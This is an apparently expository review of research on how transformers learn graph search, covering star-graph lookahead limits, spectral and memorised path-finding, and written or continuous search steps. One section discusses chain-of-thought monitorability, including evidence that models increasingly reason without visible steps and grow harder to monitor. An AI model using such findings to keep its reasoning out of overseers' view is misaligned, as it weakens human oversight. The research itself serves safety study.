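OpenAI does not offer fine-tuning for GPT-5.4, so its seven-step result comes from prompting alone. Without examples in the prompt, its official limit is five steps, but the test is very strict on sets of only 100 graphs. At depth 6, its skill scores correspond to about 207 correct answers on 500 graphs, compared with 138 expected from guessing. Luck is very unlikely to explain this difference, but the model did not pass the test at any single number of arms.

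The small transformer's success at depth 3 contradicts Bachmann and Nagarajan less than Xu and colleagues suggest. The shortest arms in the earlier study had four edges, and models failed at depth 4 in both studies. The small transformer still failed at that depth when given up to 32 layers, eight heads or four times the width.

Scale helped more on graphs with many arms than on graphs with long ones. The small transformer could not learn graphs with ten arms even at depth 3. Qwen2.5-7B, which has more than 4,000 times as many parameters, learned them perfectly, but both models failed at depth 4. Graph size doesn't explain this, because GPT-4o learned a graph of 31 vertices (ten arms of three edges) but not one of 13 (two arms of six edges).

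The exact limits are less certain than they look in the table. At depth 5, Qwen3-32B succeeded with four and five arms but failed with two, three and ten, while GPT-4o succeeded with every number except four. Two arms should not be harder than five, so some of these failures probably come from unlucky training runs. Xu and colleagues report only one score per setting, so it is unclear how often a second training run would succeed. At depth 6, however, both models failed with all five arm counts.

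### A neighbour first, then the right neighbour

Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns to output any one of the start node's k neighbours, which raises its accuracy to 1/k. In the second, accuracy on new graphs either jumps to nearly 100% or stays at 1/k while the model memorises its training graphs.

More arms make the first stage longer, and with ten arms the small transformer never finishes it. Longer arms cause failures in the second stage. The large language models always complete the first stage, so they fail only when they don't find the correct arm.

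Other researchers found the same plateau on star graphs and on more general ones. Repeated training data is unlikely to be the main cause, because Frydenlund's models also failed on nine-vertex star graphs when every training graph was new. Still, the small transformer saw the same 100,000 graphs 500 times, and memorisation is a natural outcome of that much repetition.

### Signs of a backward search

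To see how the small transformer finds the correct arm, Xu and colleagues summed the last token's attention to edges over all layers and calculated the share that fell on that arm. Attention spread evenly across the k arms would give a share of 1/k. The share stayed close to 1/k in every setting the model failed to learn, but was well above 1/k in the settings with three, four or five arms that the model solved. With four and five arms, the attention maps also show that early layers attend to the goal and later layers attend to edges closer and closer to the start.

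With two arms, the model solved depth 3 while its attention stayed evenly split between them. The researchers suggest that it may follow one arm forward and choose the other if the first does not reach the goal. A high share of attention on one arm could also arise after the model has identified that arm, so the order of attention is better evidence for stepping back. The researchers did not intervene on the attention and looked only at the last token, so they would have missed path merging at earlier positions.

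The mistakes of the fine-tuned language models support the same conclusion. Xu and colleagues took each model trained on the hardest setting it could solve and tested it on other depths. On longer arms, the model often named a later vertex on the correct arm instead of the first. Such answers made up 95% of all errors for Qwen2.5-7B.

The two-arm graph shows how such an error could arise. On an arm of three edges, two look-ups back from the goal reach the right answer. A model that always made exactly two look-ups would go from 5 to 4 to 3 and answer 3, which is on the correct arm but one step short. This would fit the results for Qwen2.5-7B, which was trained on depth 3 and did not generalise to depth 4. Models trained on depth 5 must do something more flexible, since they also solved depths 3 and 4 almost perfectly. The share of these errors was lower in more capable models, and Xu and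 colleagues suspect that those models learn several strategies at once.

### Finding a strategy and carrying it out

The same tests showed that the models could execute deeper searches than they could learn directly. Qwen3-32B, trained only on depth 5, stayed above chance up to depth 8, though its accuracy fell as depth increased. The paper's abstract gives eight as the overall maximum, but its detailed results put GPT-4o at nine. When trained directly on depth 6, however, neither model did better than guessing.

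In a control experiment, the model writes the path back from the goal before it answers, so for the two-arm graph it writes 5, 4, 3, 2. All four Qwen models learned this in about 20 updates, even at depth 20, where their skill was at least 0.99. At the reported batch sizes, 20 updates use 640 graphs for the two smaller models and 160 for the two larger ones. The 1.6-million-parameter transformer needed much longer training and still failed in a few settings with five or ten arms.

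This control changes two things at once, because it teaches the model a strategy and also lets it spread the work over many forward passes. A further experiment with the small transformer separates them better. Xu and colleagues first trained it to write the whole path back, then removed the written steps one at a time from the front:

5, 4, 3, 2 → 4, 3, 2 → 3, 2 → 2

By the end, the model outputs the first vertex without writing anything else. With two arms, it was nearly perfect up to depth 6, whereas ordinary training had failed at depth 4. This small network can therefore perform a six-step search, but ordinary training does not find the weights for it. With three or more arms, the method failed from depth 4 onward. The researchers attribute this to the model's limited capacity, but training may instead have failed to find weights that work.

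### Mixed depths and single depths

Saparov and colleagues trained small models to a lookahead of 20, which seems to conflict with a limit of three or five. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the mixture of depths in the training data. Each extra step along an arm requires one more look-up but no new operation. A model also trained on short searches can learn those first and then extend them, while a model trained only on depth 6 gets no credit until all the look-ups work together.

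The explanation is plausible, but the two studies cannot establish it by themselves, because the models of Saparov and colleagues also had no causal mask and were trained on hundreds of millions of examples. Frydenlund's experiments test it more directly. Mixing arm lengths made small star graphs learnable but did not help with much longer arms.

There is also theoretical support. Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, analyse a task in which the model applies k pairs of look-ups:

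f(x) = σ_k(π_k(… σ_1(π_1(x)) …))

The prompt supplies the tables σ, but the model has to learn the tables π during training. For example, a prompt might include the facts that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, while the model must have learned in training that a quarterback plays football. A transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers can do the whole computation when k is a power of two.

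Wang and colleagues prove that if all the training examples have the full length k, the data or computation needed grows exponentially with k. This holds for any learner that works from averages over the data, a standard approximation of gradient descent. If the training data also include shorter chains of length 1, 2, 4 and so on, the requirement grows only polynomially, whether the lengths are introduced in order or all together. The exponential bound does not apply directly to star graphs, because they have no hidden tables and every step is the same look-up.

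Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained GPT-2-style models on facts about 500 invented people and on questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?". Two-step questions took 20,000 training examples to learn, three-step questions 200,000 and four-step questions 2 million. Each model saw every individual fact but trained on questions of only one length, so with enough data a model can learn a longer chain without practising on chains of intermediate length.

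Adding shorter questions reduced the amount of data needed, greatly when training went from easy to hard but only modestly when the lengths were mixed. Mixing helped less than either the theory or the results of Saparov and colleagues would suggest. Much of the data in this task is needed because of the number of possible combinations of relations, such as "teacher" and "instructor", whereas star graphs have only one relation.

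The four-step models of Yao and colleagues had 6.3% accuracy after a million questions and 100% after two million. This abrupt improvement with more data also weakens an argument by Xu and colleagues. They doubt that more examples would much raise the limits they found, partly because performance drops from near perfect to guessing when the depth increases by one. The star-graph models that reached depth 5 had only 2,000 graphs or, in GPT-4o's case, 100.

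Pretraining is also a problem for the single-depth account. Ordinary text contains inferences of many lengths, so only the small transformer trained at a single depth. The language models could already do some of the task before fine-tuning, and no model in the table got more than one step beyond its prompted depth after fine-tuning. This fits the idea that training extends a search the model can partly do, and makes "discovery" a doubtful description of what fine-tuning on 100 graphs achieved.

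But if mixed depths are enough, it is less clear why GPT-4o reached only four steps after pretraining. Perhaps text rarely requires a long search without written steps, much as ordinary random graphs rarely have a high lookahead. A direct test would be to train a model on depth 5, which already brings it above chance on depth 6, and then continue training it on depth 6. Xu and colleagues instead restarted from the original weights each time.

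### Can overseers rely on written reasoning?

A limit on unwritten search would make it safer to supervise models by reading their written reasoning. Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend investing in this kind of monitoring but warn that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. In their main text, Xu and colleagues say the limits they report support such monitoring if similar limits exist outside planning. They go further in an appendix, where they describe written reasoning as a fundamental necessity for complex tasks.

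The experiments support only the conditional version of the claim. Monitoring depends on how far a model can search by any means it has acquired, including training on a mixture of depths or on written steps that are later removed. Both methods took small models beyond the limit for single-depth training. A limit of seven steps on a star graph also does not indicate how much harmful planning a model can do in one forward pass, because real plans may offer shortcuts that a symmetrical graph does not.

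Some evidence from ordinary text suggests that language models plan only a short way ahead. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) examines Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters and finds internal features for words the model has not yet written. A feature for "accountant", for example, makes the model write "an" instead of "a". This planning ability grows with model size, but even the large models seldom planned far ahead when completing rhyming couplets.

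Newer models give more reason for caution, because they can complete longer tasks without writing anything down. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) measures how long people need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate without written reasoning. This time horizon was about three minutes for GPT-5.5, after doubling roughly every year since 2019 across frontier models. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) gives a rough estimate of 15 to 40 minutes for the later GPT-6 Astra. Using data up to April 2026, the same team had expected models to pass seven minutes by 2028.

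Astra improved clearly on tasks that require sequential steps, including following a chain of look-ups, which is close to what star-graph tasks require. Xu and colleagues thought the limit they found was unlikely to vanish abruptly in the most capable models. Astra's results make that doubtful, although nobody has reported its depth on star graphs.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, as models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better unwritten reasoning to better pretraining and some architecture changes, and concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they scale.

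A different architecture could directly change the limit on depth. draganover (2026) writes in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* that Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which reuses its layers to get more rounds of look-ups.

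## Paths found from learned geometry and memorised graphs

The procedures in the earlier sections get from the start to the goal by following edges, either one at a time or in joined segments. A model can avoid following edges this way if it represents the graph in a space where vertices a few edges apart lie close together. The right next vertex is then roughly the neighbour closest to the goal in that space. If the graph never changes, the model can also store answers in its weights during training and look them up. On ordinary tests, the paths from either method can look exactly like those found by search.

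### Steering by the distance between edges

In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to output shortest paths on undirected graphs of 3 to 10 vertices. The prompt lists the edges, with a marker token after each one. The test graphs differ from the training graphs in structure, not only in vertex numbering. The two-layer model was 99.42% accurate, while one-layer models could not learn the task.

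The researchers found no sign of a climb or a breadth-first search. The vectors at the edge markers after the first layer instead resembled coordinates from spectral graph theory, which studies graphs through the eigenvectors of their matrices. The relevant matrix belongs to the line graph, in which every edge of the original graph becomes a vertex. Two of these new vertices are neighbours if the original edges share an endpoint. The Laplacian of a graph is

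L = D − A

where A has a 1 for each pair of neighbours and D lists each vertex's number of edges on its diagonal. The eigenvectors of L with the smallest non-zero eigenvalues change slowly from one vertex to the next, so their entries can act as coordinates. The first of them is the Fiedler vector.

Without its arrows, the two-arm graph from earlier is a chain of eight edges, and its line graph is a chain of eight vertices. The Fiedler vector gives each edge one coordinate:

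| Edge | 4–5 | 3–4 | 2–3 | 1–2 | 1–6 | 6–7 | 7–8 | 8–9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.28 | −0.42 | −0.49 |

In the second layer, one type of head attends to the edges at the current vertex and another to the edges at the goal. Cohen and colleagues turned this pattern into a procedure, Spectral Line Navigation:

1. Collect the coordinates of every edge at the current vertex and every edge at the goal.
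2. Measure the distance between each edge in the first group and each edge in the second.
3. Follow the current vertex's edge in the closest pair, and repeat from the new vertex.

When the procedure is at vertex 1 and the goal is vertex 5, edge 1–2 is 0.39 away from edge 4–5 and edge 1–6 is 0.59 away, so the procedure moves to vertex 2. It never examines the vertices between 2 and 5, because the coordinates already reflect them.

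The real procedure uses a normalised Laplacian, which reduces the influence of vertices with many edges. The Fiedler vector alone was enough for roughly 80% of graphs, and the others needed more eigenvectors. Cohen and colleagues report that the procedure was 99.32% accurate, almost the same as the model. However, they appear to have increased the number of eigenvectors for each graph until the procedure found a shortest path. A network has no correct answer to check against, so the similar accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems that the model uses this procedure.

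The evidence for the coordinates themselves is correlational. The distances between edge vectors had a cosine similarity with the spectral distances of up to 0.93 in the one-head model and 0.83 in the eight-head model, after averaging over 100 renumbered and reshuffled copies of each graph. Any representation that put neighbouring edges close together would show some correlation, and the researchers did not test whether editing the vectors changed the path.

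One prediction based on the spectral account was successful. Representing the line graph in full takes as many dimensions as the graph has edges, so a model that is too narrow should fail on graphs with many edges. Graphs with ten vertices can have up to 45 edges. Models of width 64 or more learned the task, but a model of width 32 failed unless the training graphs had at most 25 edges. However, a model that stored the edges in some other form might also run out of dimensions.

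### Two tables in the weights

These models receive a new graph in every prompt. In the other experiments in this section, the model memorises one fixed graph during training, and the prompt gives only the start and the goal.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *ALPINE*, point out that such a model can manage with two tables. An adjacency table records which edges exist, and a reachability table records which vertices can reach each goal. From vertex i with goal t, any vertex k is a valid next step if the edge i→k exists and k can reach t. They prove that a transformer with one layer and one head can hold both tables if its width grows in proportion to the number of vertices. In their simplified model, the score for moving to k is

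score(k) = M[i, k] + V[t, k]

where the feed-forward network supplies M and attention to the goal supplies V.

Training gives M a high entry for every edge that occurs in the training paths. V is less complete, because V[t, k] becomes high only if some training path to t contains k after its first vertex.

A graph with just the edges A→B and B→C shows the consequence. Suppose the training data contain each edge as a path of its own, but no path from A to C. When the model has to go from A to C, it compares two candidates:

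| Candidate | M, from A | V, with goal C |
|---|---|---|
| B | High, since A→B is a known edge | Low, since B has only appeared as the start of a path to C |
| C | Low, since there is no edge A→C | High, since the path B→C ends at C |

Each candidate has one high entry, so the model may well jump straight to C along an edge that does not exist. Training also works against the missing entry. The gradient of the loss for V[t, k] is

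Σ_i N(i, t) · p(k | i, t) − Σ_i N(i, t, k)

Here N(i, t) counts how often the training paths are at i with goal t, N(i, t, k) counts how often the next vertex is then k, and p is the model's probability for k. The only training path to C is B→C, so the second sum is zero for k = B. The gradient is therefore positive, so each update lowers V[C, B] further. Adding one training path D→B→C would make that entry high and solve the problem.

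Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in ordinary transformers trained on graphs of 100 to 500 vertices. In one-layer models, the weights for reachable pairs of vertices that were never observed together were almost as low as those for unreachable pairs. Adding layers and heads, up to six of each, barely helped the models find routes that required joining several training paths.

A follow-up suggests that the training signal is part of the cause. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025) also trained the model to predict the vertex after next. An extra matrix converts the model's scores for the next step into scores for the second step, and learns which edges exist in the process. Suppose this matrix has learned B→C from longer paths to other goals, and the training data include the path D→E→C.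 At D, the correct second step is C. To make C more likely, training raises V[C, k] for every k that the matrix links to C, including B. The model thus learns that B can reach C even if no training path that ends at C passes through B. The same update raises M[D, B], although no edge D→B exists.

The table shows percentage accuracy on graphs of 100 vertices. The first column gives the number of edges from the start to the nearest vertex that appears after the first position in a training path to the goal. This distance is two for the route from A to C.

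| Edges to an observed path | Next vertex only | Next two vertices | Next two, improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.6 | 92.0 | 94.6 |
| 1 | 86.6 | 85.5 | 90.1 |
| 2 | 63.8 | 66.4 | 72.6 |
| 3 or more | 30.8 | 36.1 | 43.8 |

The improved version replaces the extra matrix with a six-layer transformer and gives it the true next vertex during training. It still fails on more than half of the hardest routes. The benefit also depends on the model being wide enough. On 300-vertex graphs with a width of 120, basic two-step training lowered accuracy on routes two edges from an observed path from 56.2% to 50.1%. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the signals from the two steps conflict when the model has too little capacity for the graph.

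### A star graph learned by heart

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) obtained a much more positive result with a memorised star graph in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*. Their 12-layer transformer learned every edge in both directions from separate two-vertex examples. It also learned to write the path from the centre to the end of an arm for 75% of the arms, and they tested it on the other 25%.

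On memorised graphs of up to about 50,000 vertices, the model reached accuracies as high as 100% on paths it had never seen. On a graph with 10,000 arms, a random guess is right 0.01% of the time. The model could learn the task even when its only training signal came from the first vertex of the path. The same kind of model did no better than guessing when given small star graphs in its prompt.

As the successful models trained, the vector for the last vertex of each arm moved close to the vector for that arm's first vertex after the centre. The model can therefore choose the centre's neighbour whose vector best matches the goal's, which takes one comparison however long the arm is. This is easier than tracing the path back from the goal, which the model would have to learn if its weights held only a table of edges, just as it would with a graph in the prompt. When the researchers froze the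 vertex vectors at their initial values, training failed.

They contrast two ways of scoring whether v follows u:

associative memory: φ(u)ᵀ W φ(v)

geometric memory: φ(u)ᵀ φ(v)

In the first, the vertex vectors φ are arbitrary labels and the matrix W stores the edges. In the second, the positions of the vectors store the edges and also show which vertices are close without being neighbours.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that none of the usual explanations accounts for why training produces the geometry instead of a table of edges. The vectors also formed clusters when the model trained only on edges, so path-finding examples are not necessary. The model has enough space for the table, since a width of about 400 allows roughly 160,000 stored associations, which is enough for these graphs. Small models could fit the edges as a table when their vertex vectors were frozen. A geometry also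 formed without weight decay or dropout, two techniques that discourage memorisation.

On small graphs, gradient descent could also find the table faster than the geometry, in two steps rather than about 100. For graphs with few edges per vertex, the table requires at most twice as many bits as the geometry, so a preference for compact solutions seems too weak to explain the result. The researchers acknowledge that a subtler measure of simplicity might still explain it.

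The origin of the distances is partly understood. In a two-layer network that cannot form an ordinary edge table, training aligned the vertex vectors with the eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian that vary slowly across the graph. These resemble the coordinates in the shortest-path models, but they describe vertices instead of edges. The same eigenvectors dominate high powers of the adjacency matrix, which count long walks, so a model that learns only single edges can still acquire information about distant vertices. It is unknown why a deeper transformer learns this geometry instead of an edge table.

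In a star graph, the only choice is which arm to take, so a learned geometry only has to encode which arm contains the goal. On trees with a fork at every step, the models did better than chance but had more trouble, especially when the researchers withheld all the paths beyond certain first vertices.

The researchers suspect that the *ALPINE* models could not combine paths because they trained only on paths and not on separate edges. The follow-up by Zhong and colleagues casts doubt on this, because it included every edge as a one-edge path and its next-vertex model still got only 63.8% of the two-edge cases right. The lack of reversed edges is a more plausible explanation. The model needed them on the large star graph, and neither study of the two tables included them.

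### Valid taxi routes and a broken map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested memorised graphs using a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each prompt gives an origin and a destination, and the model outputs compass directions. They trained separate models on shortest routes, on shortest routes from maps with altered street lengths, and on random walks.

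The models did very well on ordinary measures. Nearly all their turns were legal, and the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new origin–destination pairs. But many intersections allow the same turns, so a model can often produce a legal turn without tracking its location. The researchers therefore compared longer continuations. In the compression test, two different routes lead to the same intersection with the same destination, and the model should accept the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, the intersection or destination differs, and the model should identify continuations that are legal in only one of the two situations.

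They also added detours by replacing the model's chosen turn with a random legal one, with a fixed probability at each step. A route to the destination always remained available.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, 1% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 69% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 52% | 0% |
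| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 74% |

The 69% success rate overstates how well the model handles detours. The training routes average a little under 40 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about two-thirds of routes would have no detour, and most of the routes that did have one must have failed.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the routes of the random-walk model. It contained streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. A map drawn from correct routes with random errors added at the model's error rate was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model's map was incoherent.

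Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) suggest in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that a model might instead learn to group states by their legal next moves. They fine-tuned models on small datasets that gave each state of a known world a random label, then checked whether the models extended these labels consistently. A transformer trained on the board game Othello was no better than an untrained one at giving the same label to different games that led to the same board. It was worse at separating different boards, and it tended to merge those with the same legal moves, which is enough to predict legal moves but not to reconstruct the board.

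A later study of the taxi models' activations, *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026), reached a different conclusion about the map. The researchers could read the current intersection from the random-walk model's activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They then edited the encoded position to place the taxi at a different intersection, one move from the goal. The model chose the correct move from the new position in 93% of 200 trials, compared with 8% when they used a random intersection instead. The model also has a "goal compass", a representation of the direction to the destination. Removing it left the turns legal but made distant destinations much harder to reach.

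The map fails because thousands of intersections share a small part of the activation space. On long, unusual routes, the signal for the current position weakens, and the model briefly treats another intersection as its current position. In 94 pairs of routes that failed the compression test, both routes led to the correct internal position, and the errors came later, on difficult continuations. Strengthening the correct position signal raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69, so the test partly measured how reliably the model tracks its position, not just whether it has a map.

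The original conclusion is better supported for the models trained on shortest routes. In the model that finds the true shortest route 97% of the time, Beckmann and colleagues could reach 90% accuracy for only 12.7% of intersections, though this model also has a working compass. Vafa and colleagues reported 91% accuracy for a probe on the same type of model, but this was averaged over positions on ordinary routes, which can hide poor results at many individual intersections.

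### Telling a lookup from a search

On a fixed graph with ordinary questions, a model's behaviour cannot show whether it searches or uses a memorised graph, because a complete reachability table gives the same valid paths as a perfect search. Detours reveal when a model has learned only common routes, but they do not distinguish the two methods either. A model that has learned the graph's layout and the direction of the goal can recover from a detour without searching, and the random-walk model sometimes fails even though it has learned the layout.

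Giving the model a new graph in the prompt rules out answers stored in the weights but not a geometry, since the models of Cohen and colleagues seem to compute one from the edge list. A better test would use graphs on which a geometric method and a search with a limited number of steps give different results. Spectral distance depends on how well connected two regions are as well as on the number of steps between them, so it can favour a neighbour with many slightly longer routes to the goal over one with a single short route. A model that chooses its steps by spectral distance should make mistakes on such graphs, while a limited search should fail when the goal is too far away. The shortest-path models had most trouble when many paths were almost as short as the best one, and longer paths were not consistently harder. This favours a geometric method, but the evidence would be stronger if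 the models and Spectral Line Navigation failed on the same graphs.

The order in which the models learned is another clue to how they find paths. The tree model that climbs from the goal learned the vertices nearest the goal first, as one would expect if each step builds on the last. The shortest-path models learned single-edge paths first and then all longer paths together, and the star-graph models learned the vertices of a path in no particular order.

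These patterns can make one method more plausible, but a model may combine several, as the tree model did with its rule about leaves. Interventions provide stronger evidence. Freezing the vertex vectors showed that path-finding on the memorised star graph depends on the learned geometry. Moving the taxi's encoded position showed that the random-walk model uses its map, although its behaviour had seemed to rule this out.

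## Search over written steps, continuous states and repeated layers

A transformer can get more computation than one forward pass allows in three main ways. It can write out the steps of its search and read them back, feed its output vector back in place of a written token, or run the same layers again. A single pass then has to do only a small part of the search, such as finding the edges that leave the current vertex.

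### Imitating a search program

In "Beyond A*" (2024), a team at Meta trained transformers to reproduce the working record of the A* shortest-path algorithm, a series of tokens showing when the algorithm adds a state to its search tree and when it removes one. After further fine-tuning, the model, called Searchformer, found optimal solutions to 93.7% of new Sokoban puzzles, in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares. It used up to 26.8% fewer search steps than the A* program it had learned from. It also did much better than models trained to output the solution directly, even though those were 5 to 10 times larger and had ten times as much training data.

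The same approach works on mazes. *Dualformer* (2024) uses the same maze data, which consists of 100,000 grids from 15 × 15 to 30 × 30. Walls fill 30–50% of the cells, and each grid comes with a complete record of the A* search. The maze models have 15 million parameters.

A model that searches in fewer written steps than its teacher probably does some of the work within a forward pass, for example by recognising a poor branch before writing it down. Writing out the search therefore moves some of the work out of the forward pass, but perhaps not all of it.

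### Reading back a written path

These experiments leave open why training finds a general rule. For trees, Yang and colleagues proved that gradient descent does find one. Their one-layer model represents each edge as a single token that contains a parent and a child. On the two-arm tree with goal 5, it writes

(5,4), (4,3), (3,2), (2,1), (1,2), (2,3), (3,4), (4,5)

One head produces the first four pairs by repeatedly finding the edge whose child is the vertex just reached. The other head tracks the stage and changes a marker when the climb reaches the root. The first head then reads the pairs the model has written and reverses them. The prompt contains two edges out of vertex 1, but the written climb contains only the one to 5, so the model no longer has to choose between arms.

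Training starts with all trainable weights at zero. To reach an error of ε, it needs roughly 1/ε updates for the climb alone and 1/ε^(3/2) for the whole task. The proof assumes that the vertex vectors are orthogonal, that parts of the attention layer are fixed, and that every training tree is a perfect binary tree. The learned rule also works on trees of other shapes if their vertices come from the same vocabulary. In an experiment with 1,024 irregular trees, the test error approached zero.

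### Depth-first search with two layers

In a general graph, the model also has to remember which vertices it has visited and return from dead ends. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* covers this case with a model that writes every move, including the returns. An unlucky search of the two-arm graph would read

1, 6, 7, 8, 9, 8, 7, 6, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5

This takes twelve moves to find a path of four edges.

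A one-layer model has trouble even with a single move. The prompt lists each edge as a source token followed by a target token, and the target's vector does not yet record which source came before it. The final position therefore cannot pick out the target it needs, so attention has to deliver a summary of the whole edge list. The proof treats this as a communication problem in which the layer's heads, width and precision limit how many bits the summary can contain, which gives the N² bound mentioned earlier for dense graphs. The bound applies to how much information one layer can deliver to one position, and *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* makes no claim about parameter count or running time.

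A second layer solves this problem. The first layer copies each token's predecessor, so every target carries its source and every written vertex carries the one before it. The second layer has two heads:

- **The forward head** finds edges that leave the current vertex, adds their targets and subtracts every vertex already written. An unvisited child gets a score of about c₁.
- **The backtracking head** looks at the written moves into and out of the current vertex. Each trip to a child and back cancels out, which leaves the original arrival. The parent gets a score of about c₂.

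Because c₁ is larger than c₂, the model backtracks only when the current vertex has no unvisited child. For example, after the sequence 1, 6, 7, 8, 9, 8, 7, the forward head finds vertex 8 and cancels it. The backtracking head cancels the trip to 8 and leaves the arrival from 6, so the model writes 6. When the model gets back to 1, the forward head cancels 6 and the model writes 2.

More layers let the model avoid some detours. After a few layers of preparation, each further layer doubles the distance over which the model can check whether a child leads to the goal, as in path merging. With k layers, where k is at least 3, the look-ahead is

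L = 1 + 2^(k−3)

| Layers | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 17 | 33 |

The model selects a child that is at most L − 1 edges from the goal, if there is one. Vertex 2 is three edges from 5, so a five-layer model selects it. The check only tests whether a child is within that distance, so the model may select a child on a longer route when a shorter one exists. The construction also needs attention without a causal mask, and it doesn't use the fewest layers possible. It would need eight layers for a lookahead of 20, which Saparov and colleagues reached with six trained layers.

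The proof that training can find depth-first search covers only the two-layer model, with the first layer set in advance. Training adjusts only the matrices that determine where the second layer attends. Every training example is a renumbered copy of one graph, a short chain leading to a vertex whose children are all leaves, and the search visits each leaf and returns to that vertex. The starting weights must also be symmetric in a particular way. From some perfectly uniform starting weights, the backtracking head never becomes active.

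Under these conditions, the model learns to make valid moves on every directed graph with the same number of vertices, including graphs with loops. The forward score grows twice as fast as the backtracking score during training, so the model tries new children before backtracking. The researchers checked this on 64,325 search states from 300 random graphs of 16 vertices. The model got most states right early in training, and the last ones it learned were those in which the current vertex also had an edge back to its parent.

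This is a strong result about generalisation from very limited data. Saparov and colleagues had trouble training models to do depth-first search on larger graphs, but the theorem is consistent with this because its constants depend on the number of vertices and those models had to learn every layer.

### One vector for a whole frontier

Writing a token forces a model to name one vertex. A chain of continuous thought avoids this by skipping the conversion to a token and using the final output vector as the next input. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, prove that such a vector can hold every vertex the search has reached. After c steps, the state is

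t_c = (1/√|V_c|) · Σ_(v in V_c) u_v

where V_c is the set of vertices within c edges of the start and u_v is the vector for vertex v. In the two-arm graph, the first steps are:

| Step | Vertices in the state | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 6 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 | 0.45 |

Two layers are enough for each step. The first copies the source and target of every edge to the marker token that follows the edge. In the second, the state attends to every edge whose source it contains and adds the targets. A feed-forward network then removes weak traces of other vertices and makes the remaining weights equal. At step 2, the state {1, 2, 6} matches the edges 2→3 and 6→7, so it adds vertices 3 and 7 at once.

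At the end, the model receives two candidate vertices and picks the one in the state. Deciding which vertex is reachable is easier than choosing the first step. As in path merging, a set that contains the ends of both arms does not show which arm to take.

With continuous states, the number of steps is about the diameter D of the graph. Zhu and colleagues compare this with a bound of order n² written steps for a graph of n vertices, the best known at the time for a transformer of fixed depth. The later depth-first construction narrows the gap by writing at most 2(n − 1) moves, since a depth-first search crosses each edge it uses at most once in each direction. Both constructions need a width that grows with the number of vertices, so they are reasonably comparable. Continuous states therefore take far fewer steps on wide graphs with short paths, but they save few or no steps on a single long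 chain.

### Do trained models use these mixtures?

Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer model with continuous thoughts to near-perfect accuracy on reachability questions with solutions of three or four edges. The same architecture got about 75% right with written steps, and a 12-layer model with written steps got 83%, compared with 50% from guessing. But the written examples showed only the correct path, so those models had to choose the right branch from the start. A model trained to write out a search with backtracking would have been a fairer comparison.

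The internal evidence fits the construction well in the first step but less well in later ones. In the first step, edges from reachable vertices received an average attention score of 2.12, and other edges received 0.04. By the fourth step, the averages were 0.29 and 0.12, while the edge on the correct path received 2.23. The model appears to keep several branches but increasingly favours the correct one. Its states had a similar pattern even when the researchers trained it to predict random frontier vertices instead of those on the correct path. They did not edit the states to test whether removing a branch changes the answer.

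It is surprising that a model should keep the other branches at all when each training example shows only one path. The same team offers an explanation in *Emergence of Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025). They simplify the second layer to one number, μ, which measures how strongly a state attends to edges leaving the vertices it contains. A vertex's weight in the next state is

β_v = λ_v + μ · Σ_(u→v) λ_u

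where λ is a vertex's weight in the current state, or zero if it is absent. A vertex with two incoming edges from the current set gains twice as much as a vertex with one. If μ becomes very large, this difference dominates and the state may lose a correct branch simply because fewer edges lead into it.

Training changes μ in proportion to

d* − F(μ)

where d* is the number of edges from the current set into the correct next vertex, and F(μ) is the average number of such edges under the model's present predictions. As μ grows, so does F(μ), and training stops when the two are equal. The state then still gives substantial weight to several branches. The exception is when no vertex has more incoming edges than the correct one, as in the two-arm graph. In that case μ grows without limit, although this should do no harm on such a graph because all the new vertices have the same number of incoming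 edges.

In an experiment, a measure of μ levelled off after about 125 passes through the data. Learning the second step took far less training. By then, the model also attended to the right edges on the third and fourth steps, which it had not yet been trained on. Its final accuracy was 96.2% on data with randomly renumbered vertices. The theory assumes that the first layer already copies the edges and that the earlier states are correct, so it explains how the search expands but not how the whole network forms.

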